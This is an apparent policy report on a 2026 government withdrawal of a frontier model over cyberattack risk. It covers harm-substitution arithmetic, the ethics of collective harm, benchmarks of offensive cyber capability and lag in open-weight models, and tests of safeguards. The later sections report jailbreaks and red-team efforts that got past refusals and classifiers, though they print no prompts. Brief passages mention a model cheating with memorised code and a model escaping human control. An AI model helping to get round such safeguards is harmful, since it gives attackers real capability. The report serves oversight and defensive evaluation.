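Restricting a well-guarded model may cause less harm by driving attackers elsewhere than the first column suggests. An attacker who knew the numbers would expect to do 0.2 units of harm with A and 3.6 with B, so he would already be using B. If most attackers are well informed, n is close to zero, the withdrawal hardly affects them, and the result depends on D. In the second column, informed attackers would prefer A, which offers them 5 units against 3.6. Attackers therefore tend to use a model when its safeguards are weak enough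 for a restriction to be useful.

There is also something odd about the attackers who do remain on A in the first case. The formula treats the 98 whom A refuses as if they went home, yet it has half of them moving to B as soon as A disappears. As Timm and colleagues observed when they compared jailbreaks, people refused by one model can look for another. Suppose that attackers whom A refuses switch to B at the same rate as attackers who lose A altogether. Much of the harm from B then happens whether or not A is on sale, and the formula becomes:

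Harm avoided = n·qA(vA − s·qB·vB) − D

On these assumptions, the withdrawal saves about 16 units in the first case and 338 in the second, again before subtracting D. So the claim that restricting the safest model increases attacks holds only if some attackers look for a substitute after a withdrawal but not after a refusal. There may be some, since a ban, unlike a refusal, makes the news. But there seems to be better support for the more cautious claim that the benefit is small when the safeguards are good and that even a modest loss to defenders would outweigh it.

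### What defenders lose

That loss may be more than modest, because a defender who repairs a flaw in widely used software protects everyone who runs it. Bengio and colleagues mention Big Sleep, a Google AI agent that searches for unknown vulnerabilities and reportedly helped stop attackers from exploiting one in 2025. The harm from delaying a single repair of this kind could exceed the 16 units that the restriction saves in the first case.

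Defenders can switch models too, so D should count only what they lose after switching. This weakens one argument against the June order. If GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7 are nearly as useful as Fable 5 to an attacker, they are probably nearly as useful to a security team, so the restriction hinders both groups less. Critics of the order can reasonably answer that changing tools in the middle of a project is disruptive, that many firms will not send their code to a Chinese service, and that nothing on the open market replaced Mythos 5 with its cyber safeguards lifted. But if substitution is imperfect for defenders, it is presumably imperfect for attackers as well.

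A withdrawal can also deprive defenders of information, because the operator of a closed model can no longer monitor an attacker who moves to an open-weight one. Kapoor and colleagues doubted that monitoring would catch much misuse in this field, because looking for vulnerabilities isn't in itself misuse and the operator has to guess the user's purpose. The value of this information therefore depends on how often the operator guesses correctly.

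Filling in real numbers is hard. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) recommends using historical frequencies, incident reports and expert review. These can help estimate the number of attackers and the damage they do, but are much less helpful for estimating the share of attackers who switch suppliers, because governments have rarely withdrawn a model from sale.

### How long a gain lasts

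The formula describes a single moment, but substitutes improve over time. Suppose that in the second case 100 attackers arrive each month, and the harm from a success with B rises steadily from 4 to 10 over six months. At first the withdrawal prevents 176 units of harm a month. This benefit shrinks as B improves and reaches zero after a little more than two months, when B is still well behind A. By then the withdrawal has prevented about 190 units of harm in total, minus whatever defenders have lost.

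Restricting A stops lowering risk before B becomes as powerful as A, because B's safeguards are much weaker. Once B is about 60% as powerful, its ease of use makes up for the remaining gap. If the government keeps A off the market after that, it sends attackers to the product that serves them better, although informed attackers would have switched by then anyway. A restriction of this kind should therefore end before substitutes become as powerful as the restricted product.

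How many months this allows depends on the real capability lag. Withholding A could lengthen that lag if rivals learn from A, for instance by distilling it.

Some benefits of a delay can outlast it. If defenders use the time to fix flaws, attackers will later find fewer of them, whichever model they use. Other preparations also last, such as keeping offline backups or dividing a network so that an intruder can't reach all of it. Bengio and colleagues include these among the ways to make society more resilient to AI-enabled attacks, but they found little concrete evidence of how well such measures work against AI risks, so officials can't assume that a delay will have lasting value.

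Who keeps access during the delay matters at least as much as how long it lasts. A delay of a few months is most likely to lead to permanent repairs if only selected defenders have access, as with the release of Mythos Preview in April. The June order took the newer model away from both attackers and defenders.

### "If we don't, someone else will"

Suppose that three companies sell equally dangerous models with equally weak safeguards, and that every attacker can switch between them without difficulty. If a government removes one or two of the models, attackers use whatever remains and harm stays the same. Removing all three eliminates the harm. Each company can truthfully say that withdrawing alone would make no difference, though the three together are responsible for all the harm.

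Jonathan Glover discussed this puzzle in *It Makes No Difference Whether or Not I Do It* (1975). He imagined a hundred bandits who twice raid a village of a hundred people, each of whom has a hundred beans for lunch. On the first raid, each bandit steals one villager's lunch. On the second, each bandit takes one bean from every villager. The villagers go just as hungry, but no bandit has made a noticeable difference to anyone. Glover argued that if it takes a hundred such acts to cause a noticeable harm, each bandit has caused a hundredth of that harm.

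The three companies differ slightly from the bandits, because each bandit takes some food, whereas removing one company changes nothing. Derek Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* (1984) has a closer case, in which two people shoot a third at the same moment and either bullet would have killed him. Neither killer made the victim worse off, given what the other did, but it would be absurd to conclude that neither did wrong. Parfit argued that an act can be wrong because it is one of a set of acts that together harm someone. The relevant group is the smallest one whose members could have prevented the harm by all acting differently, which in this case is all three companies.

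Some courts reason in a similar way. Williams and colleagues describe a man who worked at five asbestos mines, where exposure at any two would have been enough to make him ill. He would have become ill even if any one of the mines had not exposed him, but in some jurisdictions each mine would still be liable.

Parfit's argument is about what a company may do, but a government faces a different choice. "Others supply it anyway" is a poor excuse for a company that sells a dangerous product. It is a strong objection to a government policy that would remove one of three suppliers, because the policy would achieve nothing, but it is not an objection to removing all three. The critics of the June order were therefore right to ask why officials had acted against only one company, but this was not an argument against a rule that covered every comparable model.

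A government may be unable to apply such a rule to every supplier. If one of the three is foreign or has already published its weights, removing the other two achieves no more than removing one. A government that can't act on the whole group can lower risk only to the extent that real suppliers aren't interchangeable.

The argument also works better for some dangers than for others. An attacker needs only one model that will help him, so a second adds little danger. But if chatbots sometimes give dangerous medical advice by accident, the harm grows with the number of people who use them, as Williams and colleagues note. In a similar example of theirs, one model has a 1% chance of escaping human control, and adding a second could roughly double the risk.

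A commenter on *marginal risk is bs*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, shows how this changes when the risks are large. He supposes that each of three developers has an 80% chance of building a system able to kill everyone, and that the first to build one has a 90% chance of failing to make it safe. The total risk is then about 89%. Removing one developer lowers it by only 2.9 percentage points, because one of the other two would probably cause the disaster anyway. This means companies can most easily call their own contribution negligible when the total risk is highest.

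### Friction

In practice, switching takes some effort. Imagine 90 attackers spread evenly over three identical models, and suppose one in ten of those using a model gives up when it is withdrawn. Withdrawing the first model stops 3 attackers, withdrawing the second stops about 4 more, and withdrawing the third stops the remaining 83. Nearly all of the benefit still comes from the last withdrawal. If half the displaced attackers gave up each time, the first withdrawal would stop 15, which might well justify it if defenders lost little.

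Williams and colleagues set out three conditions under which one model fully replaces another for attackers. They discuss companies that weaken their safeguards because a rival has weaker ones, but the same conditions apply to withdrawing a model.

The formula holds only if attackers know that the substitute exists and can do the job. Many probably rely on famous products and don't know well which model would serve them best. Switching must also be easy. Williams and colleagues think it usually is, but that moving from a closed model to an open-weight one can be expensive. Finally, the two models must not be more useful together than separately. Williams and colleagues think this condition is the least likely to hold, because an attacker can give each part of a task to whichever model does it best. In that case, withdrawing A would also hinder attackers who mainly use B, and the formula would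 understate the benefit.

These arguments are plausible but not based on measurements, and the friction may not last. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) note in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* that running and modifying the largest open-weight models takes a lot of computing power and expertise, which limits them to well-resourced groups. But one such group can remove the safeguards and publish the modified model, which people with few skills can then download. Information about which models are easiest to misuse spreads in much the same way.

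The reduction in harm also depends on which attackers give up. Suppose that 90 amateurs would each do 1 unit of harm and 10 professionals would each do 50, for a total of 590. If a restriction deters half the amateurs and none of the professionals, the number of attackers falls by 45% but harm falls by less than 8%. A similar pattern seems likely for cyberattacks. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, an OpenAI study, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) expected most catastrophic harm from cyberattacks to come from advanced groups using AI to expand their operations. These groups are also the best able to switch suppliers.

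Friction may matter more in biology. OpenAI's threshold for a high-risk model depends on whether it gives novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats. A novice may be unable to judge whether a substitute's advice is good, and may struggle to run a large open-weight model. If the danger comes mainly from novices, making capable models less convenient could prevent harm even when substitutes exist.

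### The ratchet

If officials accepted "others supply it anyway" every time, they would allow risk to build up. Suppose that each new model is 10% riskier than the last, and that its developer compares it only with what is already on the market. If risk starts at 100, it rises to 110, 121, 133, 146 and then 161 over five releases. A rule against increases of more than 15% over the previous model would have allowed all five, while a rule that capped risk at 25% above the original level would have stopped the third.

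*Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* warns of this pattern, and *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) warns that using existing models as the baseline could easily lead to exponential growth in risk. The five equal steps are a simplification. Defences also improve, so a model that would have been alarming in one year may do little damage two years later, and a model can be more capable without being more dangerous.

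OpenAI's decision to publish the weights of gpt-oss in August 2025 shows how reasonable a single step can look. Before the release, Wallace and colleagues trained a version of the model to be as dangerous as they could make it in biology and cybersecurity. They assumed an adversary with strong technical skills and a computing budget in the millions of dollars. On outside biology tests, this version scored about 3 to 5 percentage points higher than the open-weight model DeepSeek R1-0528 with web browsing. Wallace and colleagues concluded that gpt-oss might add a small amount of biological capability to what was already available, and the results contributed to the decision to release it.

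Once released, gpt-oss became one of the existing models that the next developer could compare its own with. But OpenAI had also checked that the modified model performed worse overall than o3, a closed model it had judged to be below its threshold for high risk. That second test used a fixed standard, and a company that always applies one can't raise the level of risk it accepts indefinitely, whatever its rivals do.

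The *FMF Technical Report on Frontier Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds* (2025), from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, says that fixed standards could hold back a developer while others proceed with weaker safeguards, but that moving baselines may lead to "risk creep". Several companies' safety policies already let them relax safeguards if a competitor goes ahead without them. One company could not stop the ratchet by restraining itself, because if it kept its own models at 121 while its rivals went on to 161, attackers would use the rivals' models.

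In June, an official described a fixed standard under which any model as capable as Mythos had to go through the administration. It applied to Anthropic first because Anthropic reached that level first, regardless of how good Fable 5's safeguards were. To limit absolute risk for long, the standard would have to be applied to every later model at that level, including models from developers who have no reason to cooperate with the administration.

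## Tests of whether other models can do the same

In June a US official said that no other model surpassed the level set by Mythos, while Anthropic and its supporters said that several other models could do what Fable 5 had done for Amazon's researchers. By December 2026, test results had made it fairly clear whether each claim was true for cyberattack, but they showed very little about either claim for biology.

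### Repeating Amazon's demonstration

Anthropic repeated the exploit demonstration from Amazon's report with eight other models, and all of them succeeded, including the weakest, Haiku 4.5. Anthropic also said that three models weaker than Fable 5, Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7, found the same vulnerabilities as it did.

Anthropic did not say how many attempts each model had, what prompts it used, or whether its testers pointed the models to the faulty code. The last detail could matter a lot, since recognising a flaw in a short passage is much easier than finding it in a large program. The result is still believable, because Moussouris had described the flaws as either already public or planted by the researchers, and because Amazon and the government had the report and could have repeated the test.

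All eight models completed the task, so it is too easy to rank them or to show what the model behind Fable 5 could do on a harder one. In May, Cheng, Lucas and colleagues at Anthropic wrote in *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (2026) that Mythos Preview, a model from the same family, worried them most because it could turn flaws into partial exploits and combine these into a complete attack. Demonstrating a single flaw does not test that ability. Sources told Axios that Amazon had reached "portions" of Mythos that threatened national security. That is hard to reconcile with Haiku 4.5 doing the same thing, unless the report contained more than Anthropic described.

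### Whole attacks on a simulated network

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) runs a harder test on The Last Ones, a cyber range that simulates a company network of about 20 machines. The model starts with access to the network and must complete a chain of 32 steps to take over all of it. AISI thinks this would take a human expert about 20 hours. Each model usually gets ten attempts, with up to 100 million tokens (the word fragments that models read and write) for each.

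In April, Mythos Preview became the first model to finish the range, in three attempts out of ten. It completed 22 steps on average, while the next best model, Opus 4.6, completed 16, according to The Decoder's *Claude Mythos can autonomously compromise weakly defended enterprise networks end-to-end*. A later version of Mythos Preview finished in six attempts out of ten, and GPT-5.5 finished in three. AISI reported in *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* that the later Mythos Preview also solved AISI's other range, Cooling Tower, in three attempts out of ten. The earlier version had got stuck there.

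GPT-5.5 matters because it was on general sale when Fable 5 became unavailable. The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* was right about the early version of Mythos Preview, but Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) points out that the partners in Project Glasswing had received the stronger version. With ten attempts each, the difference between three successes and six could easily be luck, so other tests are also needed to show that Mythos Preview was ahead.

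Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, combined about fifteen cyber benchmarks into one index. On that index, Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90% confidence interval of 3 to 13 months, and GPT-5.5 was two or three months ahead. CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing body, published a direct comparison in July in *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026). One of its benchmarks, ExploitBench, gives a model 41 known flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine, along with their fixes, and scores how far the model gets towards running arbitrary code. Mythos Preview scored 57%, GPT-5.5 41% and Opus 4.8 38%. On a set of hacking puzzles, however, GPT-5.5 scored 71% and Mythos Preview 66%.

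So Mythos Preview had a large lead at writing exploits but none on the puzzles. Its lead at finding flaws is uncertain. Epoch AI found that serious vulnerabilities recorded by 21 organisations exceeded the 2025 level by 142% in April and 262% in May, as Glasswing partners searched their software. But Anthropic had offered those partners up to $100 million in credits, and older models might have found many of the same flaws with the same budget. In curl, a widely used and heavily checked code library, Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms. This result fits the reruns of Amazon's tasks, in which weaker models also found the flaws.

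Mythos 5, the model behind Fable 5, did a little better than Mythos Preview on CyScenarioBench, a benchmark from the security company Irregular that requires a model to carry out attacks from beginning to end. Mythos 5 completed 37% of runs, compared with 29% for Mythos Preview and 17% for Opus 4.8, according to figures from Anthropic that Epoch AI collected.

### Open-weight models in the summer

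AISI published its first estimate of the open-weight lag in July in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* It gave the models five attempts at each of 70 short tasks, the easiest suited to a technically minded beginner and the hardest requiring a decade's experience. GLM-5.2, released in June by the Chinese company Z.ai, did about as well on these tasks as Opus 4.6, which was four months older. On The Last Ones, it got only as far as Opus 4.5, which was nearly seven months older. AISI therefore put the lag at 4 to 7 months, down from 6 to 10 months for models released during most of 2025.

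The open-weight models were also cheaper. On tasks that both models always solved, GLM-5.2 cost $6.12 per task and Opus 4.6 cost $15.17. DeepSeek V4-Pro, another Chinese model, cost $0.28, while the comparable Opus 4.5 cost $12.50. These figures use the developers' advertised prices, and running a model on one's own machines would cost a different amount. Still, an attacker who gets more than 40 attempts for the price of one can make up for some lack of skill.

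The closed models that these two matched all came out before Mythos Preview. AISI warned that its estimate could not predict whether later open-weight models would repeat the jump that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 had made in April. SecureWorld's *Alert* went further, announcing that GLM-5.2 had just matched Mythos at finding bugs. Whether or not that is true, CAISI gave GLM-5.2 only 21% on ExploitBench, well under half the score of Mythos Preview.

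Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, was the next candidate. AISI and CAISI tested it together shortly before the planned release of its weights in late July. On The Last Ones it reached step 17 on average, while the strongest American models reached step 28.5, according to *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). It scored 32% on ExploitBench, but on none of the 41 tasks did it reach the last stage, at which an attacker can run his own code on the target. The strongest models reached that stage on 20 tasks on average. An attacker usually needs to reach it, so the 32% score made Kimi K3 look closer to frontier models such as Mythos Preview than it was.

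According to an August update, Kimi K3 finished The Last Ones once in ten attempts. An open-weight model could now, at least occasionally, take over a small, poorly defended network by itself.

| Model on The Last Ones | Average step reached (of 32) | Completed attempts (of 10) |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 | 16 | 0 |
| Mythos Preview, early version | 22 | 3 |
| Mythos Preview, later version | – | 6 |
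| GPT-5.5 | – | 3 |
| GLM-5.2 (open-weight) | 11 | none reported |
| Kimi K3 (open-weight) | 17 | 1 |
| Strongest US models in the Kimi K3 comparison | 28.5 | 6 to 7 |

### When an open-weight model caught up with Mythos Preview

In mid-August, Z.ai announced GLM-5.3, a model it had trained specifically to find vulnerabilities, and at first gave access only to selected security partners. According to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026), the company reported that GLM-5.3 beat Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol on CyberGym, a benchmark in which models try to crash programs using known flaws. GLM-5.3 trailed both models on ExploitBench. The CyberGym result means little, because Epoch AI judged in June that the best models were close to the highest score the benchmark allows.

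By mid-September GLM-5.3 was an open-weight model, and CAISI assessed it as the most capable such model for cyberattack. Anthropic published its own tests on 29 September. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) wrote in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* that Mythos Preview had been the first model that could build sophisticated exploits from beginning to end, and that models with similar abilities "have now arrived". Kumari (2026) reports in *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus* that GLM-5.3 produced a complete exploit in 50 of 410 attempts on ExploitBench, and Mythos Preview in 56. That difference could well be due to chance.

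Anthropic competes with Z.ai and has reason to portray an unguarded Chinese model as dangerous. But the comparison also shows customers that Anthropic's lead lasted only about five months, and work on real software supports the comparison. Epoch AI gave GLM-5.3 security fixes for the Firefox browser that were public but had not yet reached users. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports that the model turned them into working exploits for six releases, at roughly $1,000 each, and that a victim would have had to click only once.

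For whole attacks, though, the evidence suggests that other models trail the Mythos models. GLM-5.3 completed three of Irregular's 13 scenarios at least once, the best result the company had seen from an open-weight model, according to Help Net Security's *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (2026). Even if it had completed those three every time, it would have succeeded in only 23% of runs overall. If Irregular used the same scenarios as before, that is below Mythos Preview's 29% and well below Mythos 5's 37%.

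On the best reading of the evidence, an open-weight model matched Mythos Preview at turning known flaws into exploits between mid-August and mid-September 2026, four to five months after Mythos Preview appeared in April. The open-weight model had probably not yet matched Mythos Preview at running a long attack without help. Mythos Preview completed an exploit in about 14% of attempts in Anthropic's test, whereas the strongest models in the July government test did so on almost half the tasks. The two set-ups may differ too much for a direct comparison, but the gap is large enough to suggest that closed models had improved since April.

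### Why the estimates of the lag differ

On 16 October Epoch AI published another estimate. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* estimated that GLM-5.3 scored where the best closed models had been 6 to 7 months earlier. If those months are counted back from GLM-5.3's launch, it matched the best closed models of January or February, before Mythos Preview existed. If they are counted back from the date of the estimate, it matched those of March or April, when Mythos Preview appeared. The first reading would mean that GLM-5.3 had not caught up with Mythos Preview across the whole range of cyber tasks, which fits Irregular's results.

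AISI's lag figure of 4 to 7 months and Epoch AI's of 6 to 7 months don't necessarily conflict. They concern different models, and months are an awkward unit for measuring lag when progress comes in jumps. A model that falls just short of Mythos Preview counts as level with the model before it, so a small shortfall in skill can add two months to the lag.

The measured lag also depends on the task. GLM-5.2 was four months behind on short tasks but nearly seven months behind on the range, where it stalled after step 11. A long attack requires a model to follow a plan over many steps and recover from mistakes, and AISI could not tell whether GLM-5.2 lacked that ability or the hacking skill for the next step. Easy benchmarks make the lag look shorter because strong models score near the maximum, which hides their lead. General benchmarks can also mislead. In May, Epoch AI estimated the lag across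 all subjects at four months, less than its later figure for cyberattack.

Results also depend on how much computing a tester allows. Lyptus Research, which measures the tasks a model can manage by how long they would take a human, found that GPT-5.3 Codex could manage tasks of about 3 hours with two million tokens and more than 10 hours with ten million. The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months* reports that the same researchers put open models 5.7 months behind. Scores vary with the set-up even on a single benchmark. GLM-5.2 scored 21% on ExploitBench in CAISI's own assessment and 24% in the joint one.

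A model can also score higher if the test material was in its training data. When Irregular asked GLM-5.3 to find flaws that testers had planted in open-source code, the model used code memorized from training in roughly 80% of the successful runs examined. Comparing the altered code with a memorized original can reveal a change without showing why it is dangerous. Irregular had seen closed models do this too, so the effect on the lag is unclear. CAISI found a larger discrepancy in programming. Z.ai placed GLM-5.2 between Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8, but on a private CAISI benchmark, which could not have been in the model's training data, it did significantly worse than the older Opus 4.6.

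### What an undefended network leaves out

Nobody monitors the network in The Last Ones, so a model can scan every machine and try one password after another without setting off an alarm. In a well-run company, the same behaviour could alert a security team, which would cut the intruder off long before step 32. AISI also planted a route through the network and gave the models initial access, which a real attacker has to obtain. A 60% success rate on the range therefore does not mean a 60% chance of taking over a real company.

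The tests may also understate what the models can do. AISI found that models were still improving when they reached the limit of 100 million tokens, and a skilled person steering a model could probably get further than the model alone. The scores are more useful for comparing models, because all the models face the same empty network, but a comparison could still mislead if one model is much noisier than another.

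AISI answered part of this criticism with a harder range, Zero Energy, and published the results on 1 December. The range has no planted route, and its defences include encrypted internal traffic and automated protection on individual machines. Mathur reports in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra took control of the target in all 12 attempts and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 completed attempts, while GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. GPT-6.2 Astra's typical successful run took 15.4 hours and cost $168.

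These models also had advantages that an attacker would lack. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that AISI had switched off the models' safeguards, no security team was responding, and one important Windows protection was off for technical reasons. A router error also let the models reach internal servers without first breaking into the machines meant to stand in the way. Peter Haigh of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre said the test did not prove that a model could evade a capable security team, but he thought the newest models might already be able to break into some British organisations unaided.

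### Biology

No comparable public test exists for biology. The closest is OpenAI's 2025 gpt-oss study, but it used DeepSeek R1-0528 for comparison, which is now several generations old. The study also measured answers to questions, which may be a poor guide to whether someone could do the laboratory work.

In the biology section of CAISI's assessment, GLM-5.2 answered sensitive questions more often and in more detail than American models did. CAISI did not check whether the answers were correct, so this is evidence about how readily the model answers such questions, not how capable it is.

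The same assessment provides indirect evidence of ability. On graduate-level questions in biology, chemistry and physics, GLM-5.2 scored 91% and Mythos Preview 93%. The gap was wider on olympiad problems in the same sciences, where they scored 75% and 83%. Open-weight models thus seem close to the frontier in general scientific knowledge, closer than they were in writing exploits. But a novice trying to make a pathogen would also need help with failed experiments, and these scores are weak evidence of whether a model could provide it. AISI warns against drawing conclusions about other fields from its cyber results, so the lag of 4 to 7 months should not be assumed to apply to biology.

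### What was available in June, and what is available now

In June, the tests supported Anthropic's claim about output but not the broader claim that other models matched the capability of Mythos 5. GPT-5.5 came close on some tests and could take over a small undefended network, but it was well behind at writing exploits. The best open-weight models performed roughly as well as closed models had between November and February. The official who said that rivals had not surpassed Mythos was right about capability, even though Amazon's demonstration was poor evidence of the danger.

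By December other companies had caught up with Anthropic. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that GPT-6 Astra completed 59% of runs on Irregular's benchmark, compared with the 37% that Anthropic had reported for Mythos 5. GPT-5.6 Sol had completed 27%, close to Mythos Preview's score. Attackers can also download GLM-5.3, whose exploit-writing skills are similar to those that Anthropic had decided in April were too dangerous to sell. On the public evidence, open-weight models still do not match Mythos 5, let alone the Astra models. Haigh expects that during 2027 open-weight models will gain the ability shown on Zero Energy, according to Diario TI's *GPT-6.2 Astra supera la prueba de ciberataque más difícil del Reino Unido*.

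Most of these scores come from closed models with their main safeguards switched off. The Batch's *Claude's Benchmark Problems* points out that Fable 5's score without the classifiers describes a version the public cannot reach. GPT-6 Astra is therefore a full substitute only for an attacker who can get past OpenAI's safeguards, while GLM-5.3 is a weaker substitute that anyone can modify.

The dates also give a rough estimate of how much time the June order could have gained. If the government had kept Fable 5 off the market, an open-weight model with the exploit-writing skills of Mythos Preview would still have arrived 9 to 14 weeks after the order, depending on when attackers could first download GLM-5.3. The official who wanted time to prepare the government's defences had asked for a few weeks. The additional abilities of Mythos 5 would have remained unavailable to attackers for longer.

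## Tests of what safeguards take away from an attacker

Members of the public who use Fable 5 face safeguards that capability testers usually switch off. The danger therefore depends on how often users can get past those safeguards and how much help they get when they do.

### How the protection works

A small detector called a probe screens all traffic to Fable 5 by checking the model's internal activity for signs that a task involves hacking. Anything suspicious goes to a second classifier, a separate language model that uses the probe's result to help decide whether to block the conversation. Anthropic trained this system on examples of harmful exchanges and on attacks generated by its own automated testers. The training gave extra weight to long tasks that the model carries out on its own, because those would let an attacker work on a large scale.

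Anthropic's own apps fall back to Opus 4.8 automatically, but developers who connect their software directly to the model get a refusal unless they turn the fallback on, according to The Batch.

Anthropic backs up the classifiers with the usual refusal training and searches of past conversations for signs of misuse. *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026), the launch announcement, introduced a rule that the company keeps all traffic on models of this class for 30 days, including that of business customers. Anthropic promised not to train models on these records, which it wants for catching attacks spread over many requests. It says it aims to make jailbreaks so slow and costly that it can stop them before anyone uses them at scale. It expects the classifiers to hold for several days against continuous attack by top experts. The rest of the protection therefore depends on how quickly Anthropic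 notices a breach, which the published tests cover far less thoroughly than the classifiers.

After Fable 5 returned in July, Anthropic explained which cybersecurity requests the classifiers should block. It sorts them into four categories:

- Prohibited uses help attackers far more than defenders. Examples are writing ransomware and sabotaging power or water systems. The classifiers should block all of them.
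- High-risk dual uses include breaking into systems and writing exploits. Professional testers do this work every day with the owner's permission, but Anthropic can't yet reliably tell who has permission, so Fable 5 blocks it for the general public.
- Low-risk dual uses include scanning public systems and finding flaws that other tools can already find. Anthropic is willing to allow these, but blocks a large share of them as part of its safety margin.
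- Benign uses include debugging, installing security updates and investigating an attack. Any block here is a mistake.

Searching for vulnerabilities can fall into either of the middle categories, depending partly on what other widely available models can do. Anthropic wants to allow Fable 5 to search for flaws those models can easily find, but to block it from finding ones they can't.

### Testing before release

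Anthropic built an automated attacker and gave it up to 400 turns to make each model complete a short hacking task. Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7 could usually do the tasks, so a failure would suggest that the safeguards had worked rather than that the model lacked skill. The attacker completed 73% of the tasks with Opus 4.7, 57% with Opus 4.8 and 5% with Fable 5. SC Media quotes Anthropic as cautioning that the tasks were "mostly simple and not representative of real cyber usage". The company added that it had seen no successful jailbreak on more realistic tasks.

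The launch announcement also reports that outsiders competing for rewards found no universal jailbreak in over 1,000 hours of work, but the test was limited. Almost all of the roughly 100,000 attempts were against Opus 4.8 with similar safeguards, and only 2,000 were against Fable 5. Attempts took about 36 seconds on average, and participants could not automate them through direct access to the model. Participants succeeded twice, both times on simpler tasks and never against Fable 5.

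Specialists with more freedom had more success. Trajectory Labs, one of Anthropic's outside testers, got the protected version of Opus 4.8 to exploit a flaw in Firefox, though adapting the method to the final safeguards took five days. The firm also bypassed the safeguards on several simpler tasks, but those methods didn't work on other tasks. It spent about five more days looking for a universal jailbreak and didn't find one.

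AISI reported the most worrying results, which Anthropic quoted directly. Within a few hours, AISI's testers had a jailbreak that got Fable 5 to give single answers about finding and exploiting vulnerabilities. After about two more days, they could sometimes get it through several steps of an attack, but they could not reliably get it to complete a long one. They were still improving the method when Fable 5 went on sale. AISI warned against using these times to compare Fable 5 with other models, because the testers had been adapting their methods to a new kind of test. On 30 June, Anthropic wrote that nobody had yet found a universal jailbreak.

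So experts could extract forbidden answers from Fable 5 in an afternoon, while a whole attack was much harder. This is somewhat reassuring, because the Mythos models stood out from their rivals for their ability to combine many steps into a working exploit. But the classifiers don't always act at the start of a task. When Anthropic ran ExploitBench, an exploit-writing benchmark, with Fable 5's safeguards on, the classifiers flagged 407 of 410 attempts, after 27 turns on average.

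### Results since June

A hacker known as Pliny the Liberator announced a jailbreak shortly after Fable 5 launched and published screenshots. According to SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak*, Anthropic replied that he had got past the model's conversational refusals but not the separate classifiers. It also said that some of the answers hadn't come from Fable 5 and that the rest contained only public information. The security expert Bruce Schneier (2026) treated the restriction as already broken in *Anthropic's Fable 5 Model Jailbroken Within Days*. Discounting public information is sensible, since an attacker gains little from an answer he could have looked up, but Anthropic itself judged the examples.

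*One Jailbreak Made Headlines. We Already Had 11* (Hall, 2026) reports how many jailbreaks already known to the security group 0DIN worked on each new model. The number fell from 130 on Opus 4.7 to 91 on Opus 4.8 and 11 on Fable 5. The June shutdown interrupted the testing, so 11 is a minimum. Each jailbreak also counts equally, whether it unlocks rude jokes or malware.

When Fable 5 returned, Anthropic said that CAISI had praised the safeguards and that its revised classifier blocked the technique in Amazon's report more than 99% of the time. That figure covers one known technique, so it shows that Anthropic can fix a specific weakness once someone reports it, but not how many other weaknesses there are.

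The largest independent comparison is *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models*, by Nicola Franco of the Italian Institute of Artificial Intelligence (2026). Franco ran automated attacks using 7,826 harmful requests and counted an attack as successful only if at least four of five AI judges rated the answer harmful. The table shows his results alongside the earlier ones.

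| Test | Opus 4.7 | Opus 4.8 | Fable 5 | Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hacking tasks completed by Anthropic's automated attacker | 73% | 57% | 5% | – |
| Known jailbreaks that worked (Hall) | 130 | 91 | at least 11 | – |
| Successful attacks, cybersecurity (Franco) | – | 9.24% | 0.28% | 1.17% |
| Successful attacks, all subjects (Franco) | – | 5.76% | 2.72% | 8.19% |

In cybersecurity, Franco's results support Anthropic. Opus 4.8 gave harmful help in 21.9% of attacks that asked for exploits, while neither Fable model ever did. Across all subjects, though, the newer Fable 5.1 did worse than Opus 4.8, and it was weakest on subjects such as psychological manipulation and white-collar crime, which Anthropic's cyber classifiers aren't meant to cover. Fable 5 can therefore fairly be called "the safest version" on hacking, but that may not hold for other harms or for the next release.

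Fable 5 did better partly because it returned an answer to only 56% of Franco's attacks, compared with 91% for Opus 4.8. A blocked answer still defeats the attack, but honest users with similar questions may be blocked too. Franco used a different attacking model against Fable 5.1, so the size of its decline is uncertain. No human checked the judges' verdicts on a large scale. Franco also left out some of the finished product's safeguards, such as monitoring, so real attackers would probably succeed less often.

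Before releasing Fable 5.1 in September, Anthropic hired outside testers again. The security company Gray Swan tried to extract information for 100 harmful and 100 dual-use questions, and got useful answers to two, both dual-use. Another firm, 10a Labs, sent more than 6,700 prompts and got nothing it could turn into a weapon. No tester reported a universal jailbreak. Anthropic reported finding no evidence of a "critical severity" jailbreak for either Fable 5 or Fable 5.1. This claim is weaker than the one it made in June, because Anthropic defines a critical jailbreak as one that is universal, easy to find and easy to use. A universal jailbreak known to only a few experts might not count.

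### The comparison with unguarded models

When AISI tested leading open-weight models in the summer, safeguards hardly hindered the testing. DeepSeek V4-Pro occasionally refused a task, but AISI's testers got around the refusals with little effort. AISI points out that once the weights are public, the developer can't impose classifiers or bans on every copy, and users can often undo the refusal training.

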